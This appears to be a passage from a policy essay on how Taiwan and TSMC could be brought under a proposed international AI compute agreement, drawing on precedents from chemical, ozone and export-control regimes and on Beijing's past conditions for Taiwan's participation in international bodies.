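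> **Chip commitments (illustration).** TECRO, through its Designated Representative, shall apply the substantive terms of the Compute Agreement in the territory it represents and shall admit the Compute Agreement's inspectors. The Compute Agreement's technical body may enforce this Article by arbitration. This Article shall remain in force for two years after the United States leaves this Agreement or the Compute Agreement.

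The ART's main weakness as a model is that only AIT and TECRO can complain of a breach, and the second sentence addresses this. Under the Vienna Convention, two states can give a third state a right and agree not to withdraw it without that state's consent. But the convention covers only treaties between states, so an arbitrator might not apply its rules to AIT and TECRO. It would be safer for the technical body to sign the agreement too, as the IAEA did in 1971.

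If the United States left the compute agreement, its guarantee would end, but its agreement with Taiwan could continue. If it instead ended the agreement with Taiwan, it would still owe other governments a guarantee it could no longer honour. In either case, the two-year rule in the model clause would give those governments time to make new arrangements. Taiwan could also sign matching agreements with Japan, the Netherlands and others through its offices there, so that no single withdrawal would release it from all its promises. Taiwan's law on chip inspections would stay in force until its legislature repealed it.

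The tariff dispute suggests that other governments should take this risk seriously. Within weeks of signing the ART, Washington lost the legal basis for its main concession, although neither government had wanted that. Taipei responded by waiting to see what it would get before asking its legislature to vote. It might likewise refuse to open TSMC's fabs to inspectors until the United States and China had ratified the compute agreement, and those two governments might refuse to ratify until they knew inspectors could enter. A clause that brought both agreements into force on the same day would break the deadlock.

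An agreement through AIT and TECRO would give Taiwan less than membership would. The United States could promise that American suppliers would keep trading with TSMC, but it could not make promises on behalf of the Netherlands or South Korea. Taiwan would also have no vote. The United States could agree to consult Taipei before voting on a production cap, but American AI companies want plentiful chips at low prices, and their interests would not always match TSMC's.

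The arrangement would have a clear advantage for Beijing, which would deal only with Washington, a government it recognises, and would never have to accept a signature from Taipei. Beijing has benefited from American pressure on Taiwan before, when Washington shut down Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons programme. But if the United States took responsibility for factories in Taiwan, Beijing could see this as an American claim to authority over territory it regards as Chinese.

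Beijing would also have a practical reason to distrust the United States as guarantor. The United States wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of Taiwan, so it had good reason to report what it found there. But US companies are among TSMC's biggest customers and would gain the most from unregistered chips. Beijing would therefore want inspectors who reported to the technical body and took their data directly from the fabs. The body would need its own agreement with Taipei for that, and Beijing, as a member, would have to let it sign one.

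## Obeying treaties from outside, on chemicals, ozone and exports

Taiwan could also follow a compute agreement's rules without another government's signature, by passing laws that copy them and announcing that it will comply. Beijing would have no vote on such *unilateral adherence*. Taiwan's benefits would depend on how the agreement treated outsiders, and the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a presumption against selling them AI chips or the machines to make them. Two existing treaties, on chemical weapons and on the ozone layer, also restrict trade with non-parties, and Taiwan has fared much better under the ozone treaty.

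### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of factories that handle chemicals with both military and civilian uses. Only states can join, so Taiwan cannot. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, each with its own rule for non-members.

| Schedule | Typical contents | Trade with non-parties |
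|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nerve agents such as sarin, and their closest ingredients | Banned since April 1997 |
| 2 | Weapon ingredients with some commercial uses | Banned in both directions since April 2000 |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate |

For a Schedule 3 export, the importing government must certify what the chemicals are for, who will use them and that nobody will pass them on. The same rule covered Schedule 2 exports for the first three years, which gave governments time to join before the ban took effect, but Taiwan could not join.

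The Schedule 2 ban could have hurt Taiwan's chipmakers, which use small amounts of these chemicals to clean silicon and to change how it conducts electricity. But *CWC-Restricted Chemicals in Taiwan*, a leaked 2007 cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, reported no acute shortage. Taiwan had stockpiles from before 2000, produced a little domestically, and bought more from China. Its customs records showed imports of about $5 million worth of five Schedule 2 chemicals between January 2004 and October 2006, with China as the only acknowledged source.

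Beijing said it had broken no rule because these shipments were "internal transfers", not exports. China also supplied about half of Taiwan's Schedule 3 imports, helped by lighter paperwork. Other parties had to obtain a certificate from Taiwan's trade ministry, but Chinese sellers needed only one from a private industry association. The main harm to Taiwan's industry was therefore dependence on China. The American diplomats feared that Beijing could use that dependence to draw factories to the mainland or interrupt the world's supply of electronics.

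A compute agreement could open the same loophole in the other direction. If TSMC sold AI chips to a company in Shanghai, Beijing could call the shipment an internal transfer and not report it. The agreement would need to define a transfer by the customs border the goods cross, whatever its members think about sovereignty.

Taiwan has shown some willingness to accept chemical inspections. In March 2007 its officials told the American Institute in Taiwan that they liked the idea of inspectors from Australia, Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States visiting civilian and military sites. They ruled out inspectors from China and warned that the plan would need approval at the highest level. Beijing's own proposals began with Taiwan accepting the one-China principle. No inspections are publicly known to have followed. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign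 Affairs, has a heading on how the treaty applies in "Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan", but the text under it describes only Hong Kong and Macao.

Under these rules, Taiwan's conduct makes no difference to its Schedule 2 trade. Even if Taiwan opened every chemical plant to inspectors, a Japanese company could not lawfully sell it a Schedule 2 chemical.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and used by electronics factories to clean circuit boards. Article 4 required parties to stop importing CFCs from any "State not party" in 1990 and to stop exporting them to one in 1993. It also required them to consider banning imports from such states of goods made with CFCs. A ban would have threatened much of Taiwan's electronics trade, but the parties decided in 1993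 that it was not feasible.

As an exception, Article 4(8) allows parties to trade with a state outside the protocol if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to prove it. The parties used this clause at their Copenhagen meeting in November 1992, where UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia from 1 January 1993 until the protocol came into force for it. A year later the parties extended a similar exemption for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which had not yet ratified an amendment, on condition that each sent figures for 1993 by the following March.

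Taiwan sought recognition of its CFC cuts at the Copenhagen meeting and failed. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) records that an observer from a non-governmental organisation announced a 30 per cent cut in CFCs in "one area of one country" and asked the parties to record its data. A government delegate objected that the area was a province, that the protocol already bound it, and that its figures should go through the national government. The report names neither speaker, but Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute was among the observers, and British papers mention a public statement by the Taiwanese in Copenhagen.

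Those papers explain why the clause did not help. British officials had been asking other governments about applying the protocol to Taiwan without recognising it as a state. According to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the public statement ended any chance that Beijing would agree. Beijing had no veto, since two-thirds of the parties could decide, but governments were unlikely to risk losing China's participation. Britain's environment department regarded that participation as "the jewel in the crown", according to Hogwood's *Montreal Protocol* (1993).

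The United States and Japan had already found another solution. They reasoned that Taiwan, which they did not regard as a state, could not be a "State not party", so Article 4 did not restrict trade with it. Britain wanted the European Community to agree, partly because Hong Kong traded CFCs with Taiwan and British companies owned plants there. In *Montreal Protocol*, a legal adviser's opinion, Barrett (1993) called this reading legitimate but "rather literal", and noted that it did not fully fit the treaty's environmental aims. The reading gave Taiwan freer trade than any recognised state outside the protocol, and so removed the pressure to comply. British officials thought they could tell Taipei informally that the reading depended on good behaviour, but doubted they could enforce this condition.

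The Community's own regulation restricted trade with "non-Parties", and the European Commission thought that included Taiwan. Barrett warned that this could produce an "unliftable ban", because Beijing would deter the parties from ever meeting the condition for lifting the restrictions. Fletcher, an official in Britain's trade department, pointed out that if Taiwan's CFC policy fell short, governments could still act against Taiwan under the exception in trade law for protecting life and health, though the protocol itself would not require them to.

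The European Union later wrote a better rule, which kept the test in Article 4(8) but removed the two obstacles, the word "State" and the need for a vote by all the parties. Its ozone regulation of 2000 restricted trade with any "territory not covered by the Protocol" but let the Commission lift the restrictions if the territory's authorities complied and submitted data. The Commission lifted them for Taiwan, under its WTO name, after finding that it was in full compliance and had sent its figures to the protocol's secretariat.

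Taiwan has continued to follow the Montreal Protocol through its own law. The WTO's *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* lists a Taiwanese import ban on ozone-depleting substances, under a regulation named after the protocol. Taiwan is also reducing its use of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, aiming for an 80 per cent cut by 2045, to match a later amendment.

A compute agreement could adopt the European version:

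> **Trade with complying territories (illustration).** If the authorities of a territory outside this Agreement apply the Agreement's rules in law, admit its inspectors and submit the data required of Parties, each Party shall trade with that territory as it would with a Party. The Inspectorate shall certify whether the authorities meet these conditions. A certificate lasts until two-thirds of the Parties vote to withdraw it.

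Under this clause, ASML could sell TSMC a lithography machine as soon as Taiwan had its certificate. Governments would not have to vote to admit Taiwan, and any that wanted to exclude it would have to persuade the others. The certificate has no expiry date because chip records cannot depend on a new decision each year. Under the Scher draft, however, either the United States or China can veto the technical body's decisions, so the agreement would have to exempt certificates from that veto. Taiwan would still have to follow the agreement's rules without a vote on them.

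### Taiwan's export controls

Taiwan already copies the rules of several arms-control groups that it cannot join. Its Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities". Taiwan's list of these goods follows the European Union's list of items with both civilian and military uses, which combines the lists of four groups of supplier governments. Those lists cover nuclear goods, missiles, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms and related technology. Exporting listed goods without a permit to a restricted destination, such as Iran or North Korea, can bring up to five years in prison.

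Copying the export control groups' lists gives Taiwan a list that its trading partners understand, and Beijing has no opportunity to object. But Taiwan gets the list late, cannot influence it, and inherits the groups' problems. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the group on conventional arms, decides by consensus, and Russia, a member, has blocked many updates since 2022. Several members now add their own controls on advanced chip equipment, so Taiwan has to choose which members to copy.

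A second list names foreign organisations and people. On 10 June 2025 Taiwan added 601 entries to it, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. That brought the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). Taiwan's trade administration said it mainly follows the lists of friendly countries and the UN Security Council.

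Reports differ on what Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC requires. The Star's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025) says Taiwanese companies need approval to send the two firms any product. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), a summary of the official statement, limits the requirement to controlled items. The narrower reading is probably right. American rules had already stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020, but the listing made such sales a matter for Taiwan's own officials and courts as well.

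In September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, but suspended the restrictions within days. Later that year it proposed adding 18 items to its list of export-controlled goods, including quantum computers and more types of chipmaking equipment. The South African restrictions would worry parties to a compute agreement, because Taiwan used chip controls in a dispute over its diplomatic status. The agreement could list the only grounds on which Taiwan and every other member may refuse a shipment.

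The largest known failure of control involved TSMC itself. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a logic die that TSMC had made. TSMC appears to have produced such dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, without knowing that they were going to Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number in 2025 at more than two million. Each was perhaps a third as powerful as an H100. If they all worked, they would have equalled

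2,000,000 × ⅓ ÷ 10,000 ≈ 67

of the 10,000-chip batches in the earlier example. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay the US government $1 billion or more.

Taiwan's permit system, American officials and TSMC's own customer checks all failed to catch those shipments. A registry at the fab would not have been enough either, because TSMC would have recorded the dies correctly but under the wrong customer's name. Inspectors would have had to follow the dies to the data centre.

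Taiwan has also struggled to control exports of older technology. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that one Russian company had imported more than $20 million worth of computer-controlled machine tools in 2023, nearly all of them made in Taiwan, despite Taiwan's sanctions on Russia. Including the Super Micro servers, this is the third large leak, and all three went through intermediaries. Other exporting countries have similar trouble, so the leaks are weak evidence about Taipei's good faith. But they suggest that other governments would want more than a promise that Taiwan's law matched the agreement's rules.

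### Whether a declaration would bind Taiwan

Governments sometimes bind themselves by making a public promise. Australia and New Zealand sued France over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, and in 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally obliged to stop testing in the atmosphere because its president and ministers had said publicly that it would. The court considered the promise binding because France had meant to bind itself, and no other government had to accept it.

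In 2006 the International Law Commission, the UN body that helps codify international law, set out guiding principles based on this case and others. A declaration binds a state only if its terms are clear and specific, and courts should read unclear promises narrowly. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can make a declaration, and the state may not revoke it arbitrarily. In a 1986 case between Burkina Faso and Mali, the court refused to treat a remark by Mali's president to journalists as binding, partly because the two governments could easily have made an ordinary agreement instead.

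The principles refer only to states. A government that considers Taiwan a state could easily apply them to Taipei. Other governments could argue that the rule is based on good faith, so an authority that controls territory and makes agreements should also keep its public promises. This extension of the law is reasonable, but no international court has adopted it. Nor could anyone sue Taiwan at the International Court of Justice. A declaration from Taipei might therefore create a duty, but a government relying on it could not be sure that it did and would have no obvious place to enforce it.

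The compute agreement could remove the doubt by specifying a declaration's legal effect. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, lets an "authority representing a people" in certain conflicts accept its rules by sending a declaration to the Swiss government. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, did so in 2015, and Switzerland accepted the declaration over Morocco's protest. Taipei would not want to be compared with a liberation movement, but the Pacific fisheries convention has a similar provision that gives legal effect to Taiwan's written commitment.

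Taiwan's own law could make a declaration more reliable. In 2009 its legislature approved the two main UN human rights covenants and President Ma Ying-jeou signed the instruments, but the UN refused to accept them. Taiwan passed an act that gave the covenants the force of domestic law from that December. Beginning in 2013, it invited foreign experts to Taipei to examine its record, as UN committees would normally do. A chip law could work the same way, with penalties for false records and a right of entry for the agreement's inspectors.

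The legislature could repeal such a law by an ordinary majority, but under the model clause on complying territories, Taiwan would then risk losing its certificate, and with it TSMC's access to new machines. That risk would probably do more than the case law on declarations to make Taipei keep its promise.

### Control through companies and machines

Other governments can also reach TSMC without asking Taipei. The strongest tool is the American Foreign Direct Product Rule, which the ART would oblige Taiwan to follow. The rule covers a chip made abroad if it meets two conditions. First, American technology or software went into it, or a factory made it with equipment based on American technology. Second, it is of a restricted type or bound for a restricted customer. The maker needs a US licence to ship any chip that meets both. Every leading-edge fab uses American technology somewhere, so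 in practice leading-edge chips always meet the first condition.

Since cutting off Huawei, Washington has used this power to impose more detailed requirements. In November 2024, after TSMC's die was found in Huawei's processor, it ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. A January 2025 rule required chipmakers to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise, for example by having a trusted packaging company confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC therefore had to start sorting AI chips from phone chips on a foreign government's instructions, as a registry would also require.

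Controls on equipment take longer to have an effect, but the effect is greater. Taiwan imported about $17.6 billion worth of chipmaking machines and parts in 2024, according to the Commerce Department's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*, and $3.3 billion of that came directly from the United States. American influence extends beyond this 19 per cent, because ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source made in California. The Dutch government could make lithography licences conditional on buyers reporting what they make with the machines. ASML's engineers already work inside TSMC's fabs to maintain the machines, and inspectors could check TSMC's declarations against the machines' logs of how many wafers they have processed. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its most advanced machines remotely.

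Contracts are a third route. Nvidia pays TSMC to make its chips, and could require a serial number on each one, a monthly count and a right to audit the count. If the US government required every American chip designer to include these terms, they would cover most of the world's AI chips. TSMC already reports to foreign regulators on matters that Taiwan does not regulate. For example, because its shares trade in New York, it files a yearly report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on whether its products contain minerals that finance armed groups in central Africa.

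Together these measures could produce a fairly complete record of new AI chips and stop many forbidden sales, but they would not give inspectors a right to enter a fab. TSMC could invite them in, but Taipei might object, since its national security law protects manufacturing processes at 14 nanometres and below as core technology. TSMC would also owe its duties to Washington, The Hague or Nvidia, so the other parties to a compute agreement would have no commitment from the company to rely on.

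The obvious objection is that all this bypasses Taiwan's elected government. Taiwan's voters cannot remove the American officials who decide what their largest company may sell, and a factory could lose orders or machines under rules that no Taiwanese legislator has debated. It would also suit those who say that Taipei is not a government, by showing that the world could regulate Taiwan's main industry without involving a Taiwanese government.

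Defenders of these controls can fairly reply that every country sets conditions on its own exports. They can also reply that TSMC is free to refuse American technology, but that is not a serious option because the company cannot make leading-edge chips without it. Taipei has mostly chosen to cooperate with American controls, which weakens the claim that they override its wishes. But the policies it agreed to were aimed at China's access to chips. Taiwan's voters have never been asked about limits on their own country's production, or about inspectors who report to Beijing as well as Washington.

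The objection is weakest against a temporary measure. The United States and the Netherlands could introduce reporting rules while the larger agreement is still being negotiated, and set them to expire once Taiwan has a law covering the same matters. Taiwan's legislature could then take over the system whenever it chose, and would have good reason to.

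## Beijing's conditions and likely objections

Beijing cannot stop the Dutch government from attaching conditions to a lithography licence, or Taiwan's legislature from passing a law on chip inspections. But a compute agreement would need China as a member, so Beijing would have to accept, or at least ignore, whatever part the agreement gave Taiwan. It has accepted or ignored Taiwan's participation in other bodies, and its past choices give some idea of what it would demand.

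### What Beijing says it requires

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its terms in a 1993 white paper, available as China Daily's *The Taiwan Question and Reunification of China*. The State Council ruled out a seat for Taiwan in any organisation of sovereign states. Beijing would consider letting Taiwan take part in such a body's activities, but only on the premise of one China, in keeping with the body's statutes, and in a manner "agreeable and acceptable to the Chinese Government". In principle, Taiwan could not join other intergovernmental bodies either. The State Council treated APEC and the Asian Development Bank as exceptions that Beijing had agreed to in advance, with China taking part as a sovereign state and Taiwan only as a region of China.

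A second white paper, *The One-China Principle and the Taiwan Issue* (2000), is slightly softer. The State Council wrote that it had made arrangements for Taiwan in bodies that accept "regional membership", including Taiwan's planned seat at the WTO. It did not repeat that Taiwan was in principle ineligible for other bodies. It also offered to settle Taiwan's "international space" for economic, cultural and social activities in political talks under the one-China principle. Limits on military computing would not fit easily into any of those categories.

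In both papers Beijing insisted that these arrangements were ad hoc and could not serve as a "model" for other bodies. It would therefore object if negotiators cited the WTO as a precedent. But treating each arrangement as ad hoc also lets Beijing make an exception for one body without committing itself to making others.

### Testing the conditions

Beijing's closest thing to a fixed requirement is that Taiwan take part under a name that does not imply statehood. In the main bodies that both belong to, Taiwan appears as a customs territory, a fishing entity or some version of "Taipei". It keeps the name "Republic of China" in the Asian Productivity Organization, which Beijing has not joined. But an acceptable name is not enough to secure Beijing's consent. Beijing opposed Taiwan's application to the CPTPP trade pact even though Taiwan applied under its WTO name.

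Taiwan can get a fuller role in bodies that are open to non-states. Its seats at the WTO and in the Pacific fisheries commission depend on clauses that do not require statehood. WHO and ICAO have no such clause, but Beijing let Taiwan attend their assemblies for a time, without a vote.

Beijing joined APEC at the same time as Taiwan and the WTO just before it, but it has also entered organisations where Taiwan was already a member. Taiwan was a founding member of the Asian Development Bank in 1966. When Beijing joined in 1986, the bank renamed Taiwan "Taipei, China", and Taipei boycotted the next two annual meetings before returning under protest. Taiwan had also belonged to the World Organisation for Animal Health for decades when Beijing took up its seat there in 2007, and the other members then reclassified Taiwan as a "non-sovereign regional member". If the United States, the Netherlands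 and Taiwan began chip inspections before a compute agreement existed, Beijing might accept the inspectors but demand a similar downgrade for Taiwan as a condition of joining.

Beijing also expects other governments to consult it before including Taiwan in international bodies. Brookings' *Taiwan in the World Health Assembly* (2009) describes the months of negotiation behind Taiwan's first WHO invitation, which followed an understanding between Beijing and Taipei, and warns that the deal would not yet be easy to replicate. Taiwan has taken part without such consultation mostly where Beijing was absent, as in the southern bluefin tuna commission, or joined later, as with nuclear inspections.

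In *China-Taiwan Relations Re-Examined*, Chen and Cohen argue that politics tied the 1992 Consensus to cross-strait agreements, including the 23 that the two sides concluded under Ma Ying-jeou, and that this link led to the crisis in relations under Tsai Ing-wen. Beijing has described Taiwan's access to ICAO in similar terms. In 2016 a Chinese spokesman said Taipei's earlier attendance had depended on "temporary arrangements", which Taiwan Sentinel links to the Ma government's acceptance of the 1992 Consensus.

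Beijing was less generous under Ma than this suggests. In September 2011 a Taipei Times editorial complained that Beijing was still blocking Taiwan in other organisations, despite the "diplomatic truce" Ma had announced. Taiwan has also gained or used seats under presidents Beijing distrusted. Chen Shui-bian's government took Taiwan into the WTO, although on terms from 1992, when Taipei still officially sought unification. It also signed up to the Pacific fisheries rules, and no earlier bargain explains why Beijing tolerated that. Lai Ching-te's envoy attended APEC in 2026. Taipei's acceptance of one China therefore seems to matter a great deal for invitations but much less for seats Taiwan already holds by right.

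A speaker at the Brookings event *International Organizations and Taiwan* (2011) offered another explanation. The speaker described a long contest over which government represents China, and said Beijing later also came to fear that Taiwan was using participation to build a separate state. On this view, Beijing cares more about what it thinks Taipei is trying to achieve than about the form of Taiwan's participation. That would explain why ICAO could receive "Chinese Taipei" in 2013 but not under the same name in 2016, when Taiwan had a different president.

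People close to Beijing have disagreed about how flexible to be on Taiwan's participation in international bodies. A leaked diplomatic cable, WikiLeaks' *Cable 08BEIJING2927* (2008), reports that some of the US embassy's contacts expected considerable flexibility over the WHO, while others wanted to keep Taiwan out of any UN-affiliated body where its presence might suggest that it was a country.

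The last possible explanation is that Beijing gives way when it wants something. It wanted to enter GATT, to host a successful APEC summit and to keep nuclear weapons out of Taiwan. This is plausible but hard to test, because an observer can nearly always find some interest afterwards to explain a concession. Beijing also had an obvious interest in good information about Covid-19, but Taiwan still did not get into the World Health Assembly.

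| Condition | Cases that fit | Cases that do not | What it seems to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name without statehood | WTO, APEC, ADB, fisheries | CPTPP application | Necessary but not enough |
| A body open to non-states | WTO, APEC, Pacific fisheries | WHO and ICAO attendance; CPTPP application | Whether Taiwan can get a new seat |
| Beijing enters first or together | WTO, APEC | ADB, animal health, nuclear inspections | Helpful, not essential |
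| Prior consultation | APEC, GATT, WHO, ICAO | Bluefin tuna, nuclear inspections | Usual where Beijing has influence |
| Taipei accepts some form of one China | WHO 2009–2016, ICAO 2013 | Pacific fisheries 2004, APEC 2026 | Invitations more than seats |
| Beijing wants something | GATT, nuclear inspections, APEC 2026 | WHO during Covid-19 | Helpful, but hard to test |

These cases also differ in whether Beijing could have kept Taiwan out. Taiwan got lasting seats at the WTO, APEC and the Pacific fisheries commission, where Beijing had no veto. It got only single invitations at WHO and ICAO, where Beijing's objection was decisive in practice. The Atlantic tuna commission is a partial exception, because Beijing took part in the talks on the protocol that would give Taiwan a vote. China would have a veto over a compute agreement, at least by refusing to join. Beijing would therefore probably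 offer Taiwan something closer to its treatment at WHO than to its seat at the WTO, unless Beijing badly wanted the agreement.

Beijing's conditions for dialogue would be a difficult starting point for Taipei's present government. Pacific Forum notes that in 2024 they included naming the 1992 Consensus and describing Taiwan as part of one China. Pacific Forum judged this politically impossible for a president from Lai's party.

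### Five likely objections

Beijing is not known to have taken a position on Taiwan's role in a compute agreement. The objections below are inferences from what it has said about other bodies.

Taiwan's signature would trouble Beijing because Taiwan would qualify for the agreement through its government's control of the chip fabs. The State Council argued in its 2000 white paper that long separation "has not imbued Taiwan with a status and rights in international law". If control of fabs earned Taiwan a signature beside China's, control of ports and airspace might earn it signatures on other agreements, and each would make unification harder. Governments with separatist regions would understand this worry.

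The Pacific fisheries commission is evidence against the objection that including Taiwan would set a precedent. For more than twenty years it has given Taiwan rights and duties based on the boats Taiwan controls, and Taiwan has not been able to turn this into a general right to join treaties. A compute agreement could likewise let Taiwan sign a separate document, and could include Beijing's own statement that the arrangement is not a model for other bodies.

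Beijing would probably object even more strongly to inspectors who came at Taipei's invitation. It regards Taiwan as a province, and few governments would let a province invite foreign officials into its most important factories. Beijing could also point to Iraq, where US intelligence used UN weapons inspections in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the government. American newspapers reported this in 1999. Inspectors in TSMC's fabs might gather information for Washington, or give American officials a permanent reason to be on the island.

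One precedent for inspections in Taiwan is the work of the IAEA, whose inspectors have operated there throughout Beijing's four decades in the agency. Beijing could reply that it inherited those inspections, but its concession on air travel is more relevant. In the 1993 white paper, it claimed control over foreign flights to Taiwan because airspace is part of a country's territory, but it consented to flights by private British, German and Canadian airlines after consulting their governments. Chip inspectors could similarly work for a private firm under contract to the agreement's technical body, which would tell Beijing about each visit and arrange entry with Taipei. Taipei could accept Beijing being notified, but letting Beijing refuse visits would defeat the purpose of the inspections.

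Beijing's case against Washington as guarantor would draw on a third white paper, from 2022, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2022). In it, the State Council accused the United States of inducing other countries to help Taiwan expand its international space and of using the island to contain China. A guarantee would give Washington a treaty-based role in Taiwan, and Beijing might fear that it would also give Washington a reason to intervene. If the United States had promised that inspectors could reach TSMC's fabs, a Chinese blockade would put the United States in breach, and an American president could argue that the navy had to restore access.

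Negotiators could limit the guarantee to what Washington already controls, such as American technology and purchases by American companies. The text could state that it creates no right or duty to use force. Beijing would still dislike the arrangement, but it would have more reason to tolerate a guarantee that made American companies account for the chips they bought in Taiwan.

If Taiwan had a vote, Beijing could object that one country had two votes. In 1993 it rejected such an arrangement, which it called "one country, two seats". The objection has some force in a security agreement, where Taiwan would often vote with Washington on limits that applied to China's army. It is weaker as a point of principle, because Hong Kong and Macau vote separately from China at the WTO, and the Soviet Union had three votes in the UN General Assembly because Ukraine and Belarus also had seats. In those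 cases, however, the central government had agreed to the extra votes and expected to control them.

Taiwan might be given a narrower vote, covering inspection procedures, equipment sales and production caps, which affect its fabs directly, but not limits for military data centres. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, most parties would have no vote on major decisions, so Taiwan could lack one without being singled out. It would then need some other protection, such as a right to appeal if it is refused a machine.

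The agreement's wording might take longest to settle. Beijing would want it to mention Resolution 2758 or the one-China principle. In its 2025 position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 183 countries that have diplomatic relations with China "on the basis of the one-China principle". Beijing could argue that nearly every party has therefore already accepted the principle, so the text has no reason to avoid it. It would also suspect that Taiwan's supporters would cite any omission as recognition.

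Many of those 183 governments have only their own one-China policies, which differ from Beijing's version, and Beijing seems intent on erasing that difference, according to a paper for the Wilson Center (2023). If they signed Beijing's version, they would be agreeing to something new. It would be easier for a conference chairman to read out a statement acknowledging Beijing's view, as the GATT chairman did in 1992, and for Taipei to file its own statement.

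A footnote might also work. In 2012 Serbia and Kosovo agreed that Kosovo would attend regional meetings with an asterisk after its name. The asterisk referred to a footnote that described the designation as "without prejudice to positions on status" and cited both a UN resolution that Serbia relies on and a court opinion that Kosovo prefers.

A compute agreement with China as a founder would probably have a Chinese text of equal authority, and negotiators would have to choose between the different Chinese names that Taipei and Beijing use for "Chinese Taipei". The WTO and APEC largely avoid this problem because neither has to print an official Chinese version of the name. The WTO's official languages are English, French and Spanish, and APEC works in English. Negotiators of a compute agreement could make the English text the only authoritative one or identify each member's area by a code.

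### Taiwan at the 2026 summits

Taiwan came up at all three meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026, but mainly over arms and independence. At the first, in Beijing in May, Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. On the flight home, Trump told reporters he had not decided whether to proceed with a major arms package for Taiwan. He said of Xi's opposition to independence, "I heard him out", and added that he had made no comment, according to the Associated Press report *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties* (WTOP News, 2026).

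Trump also said that the Six Assurances had come up. In these non-binding principles from 1982, the United States said, among other things, that it had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales to Taiwan. Some analysts thought that Trump's discussion with Xi might have violated that assurance. Trump later said he was holding back an arms package worth about $14 billion and called it a "very good negotiating chip", according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi summit in Washington begins with great fanfare but low expectations* (2026).

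In Washington on 24 September, Xi urged the United States to "oppose" Taiwan's independence, according to the Chinese account. The United States usually says it "does not support" independence, which leaves it free to accept any peaceful outcome both sides agree on. The American fact sheet on the visit did not mention Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026)). The top US envoy to Beijing said the next day that policy had not changed (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026)). Taiwan's foreign ministry criticised Beijing's version of the meeting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the summit left the question of Taiwan unresolved.

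According to Beijing's account, Trump said in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, which is the usual formula. The White House had not issued its own account when Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* appeared. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times that the statement was an important part of the talks. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, had predicted that Taiwan would be a peripheral issue at most. Arthur Zhin-Sheng Wang of Taiwan's Central Police University similarly believes that the Trump administration does not regard Taiwan as a core issue between the two powers, according to Fair Observer. Beijing's account treats Taiwan and AI safety as separate subjects and does not suggest that Taiwan's chip factories might connect them.

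### Why Beijing might want Taiwan covered

Beijing would have reasons to want TSMC's fabs under inspection. It would learn from a registry that began there how much computing power the United States was acquiring. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. If regulators adopt the rule, a cap on TSMC's production would hurt American companies far more than Chinese ones. Chinese buyers would still lose some chips, because TSMC also makes the Nvidia processors they can import under licence.

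Beijing's preferred outcome might be strict rules for Taiwan's fabs and no separate role for Taiwan's government. To get this, it could offer to accept the agreement's duties on Taiwan's behalf. In 1993 it claimed the "right and obligation" to represent the whole of China in international organisations. The offer would have some appeal for other governments because it would avoid a dispute over who may sign and give them a recognised state to hold responsible.

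Beijing could not get inspectors into Taiwan's fabs without Taipei's help, and Taipei would be unlikely to cooperate with an agreement that treated it as a local branch of China's government. Accepting an offer from Beijing to take responsibility for Taiwan's compliance could also be dangerous. If TSMC then hid a batch of chips, Beijing could say that it had a treaty duty to enforce the rules on the island, and other governments would have weaker grounds for objecting because they had accepted the offer.

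A more useful version of the offer would let Taipei make its own commitments while Beijing described them in its own terms. In its 1993 white paper, Beijing promised that Taiwan could conclude commercial and cultural agreements with foreign countries after unification. Beijing could call a chip registry a commercial agreement and permit it before unification as an ad hoc arrangement. Taipei would reject that description but might still sign, just as it has attended APEC while disputing Beijing's account of why it may do so.

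Beijing might also consent in exchange for concessions from Washington, such as looser chip controls, a smaller arms package or a statement that the US "opposes" independence. Trump's remark about a negotiating chip suggests that he would at least consider the smaller arms package, and Xi has already asked for the statement on independence. Taipei would then gain a place in the compute agreement but lose some of the American support it relies on for its defence, and it might prefer to stay out.

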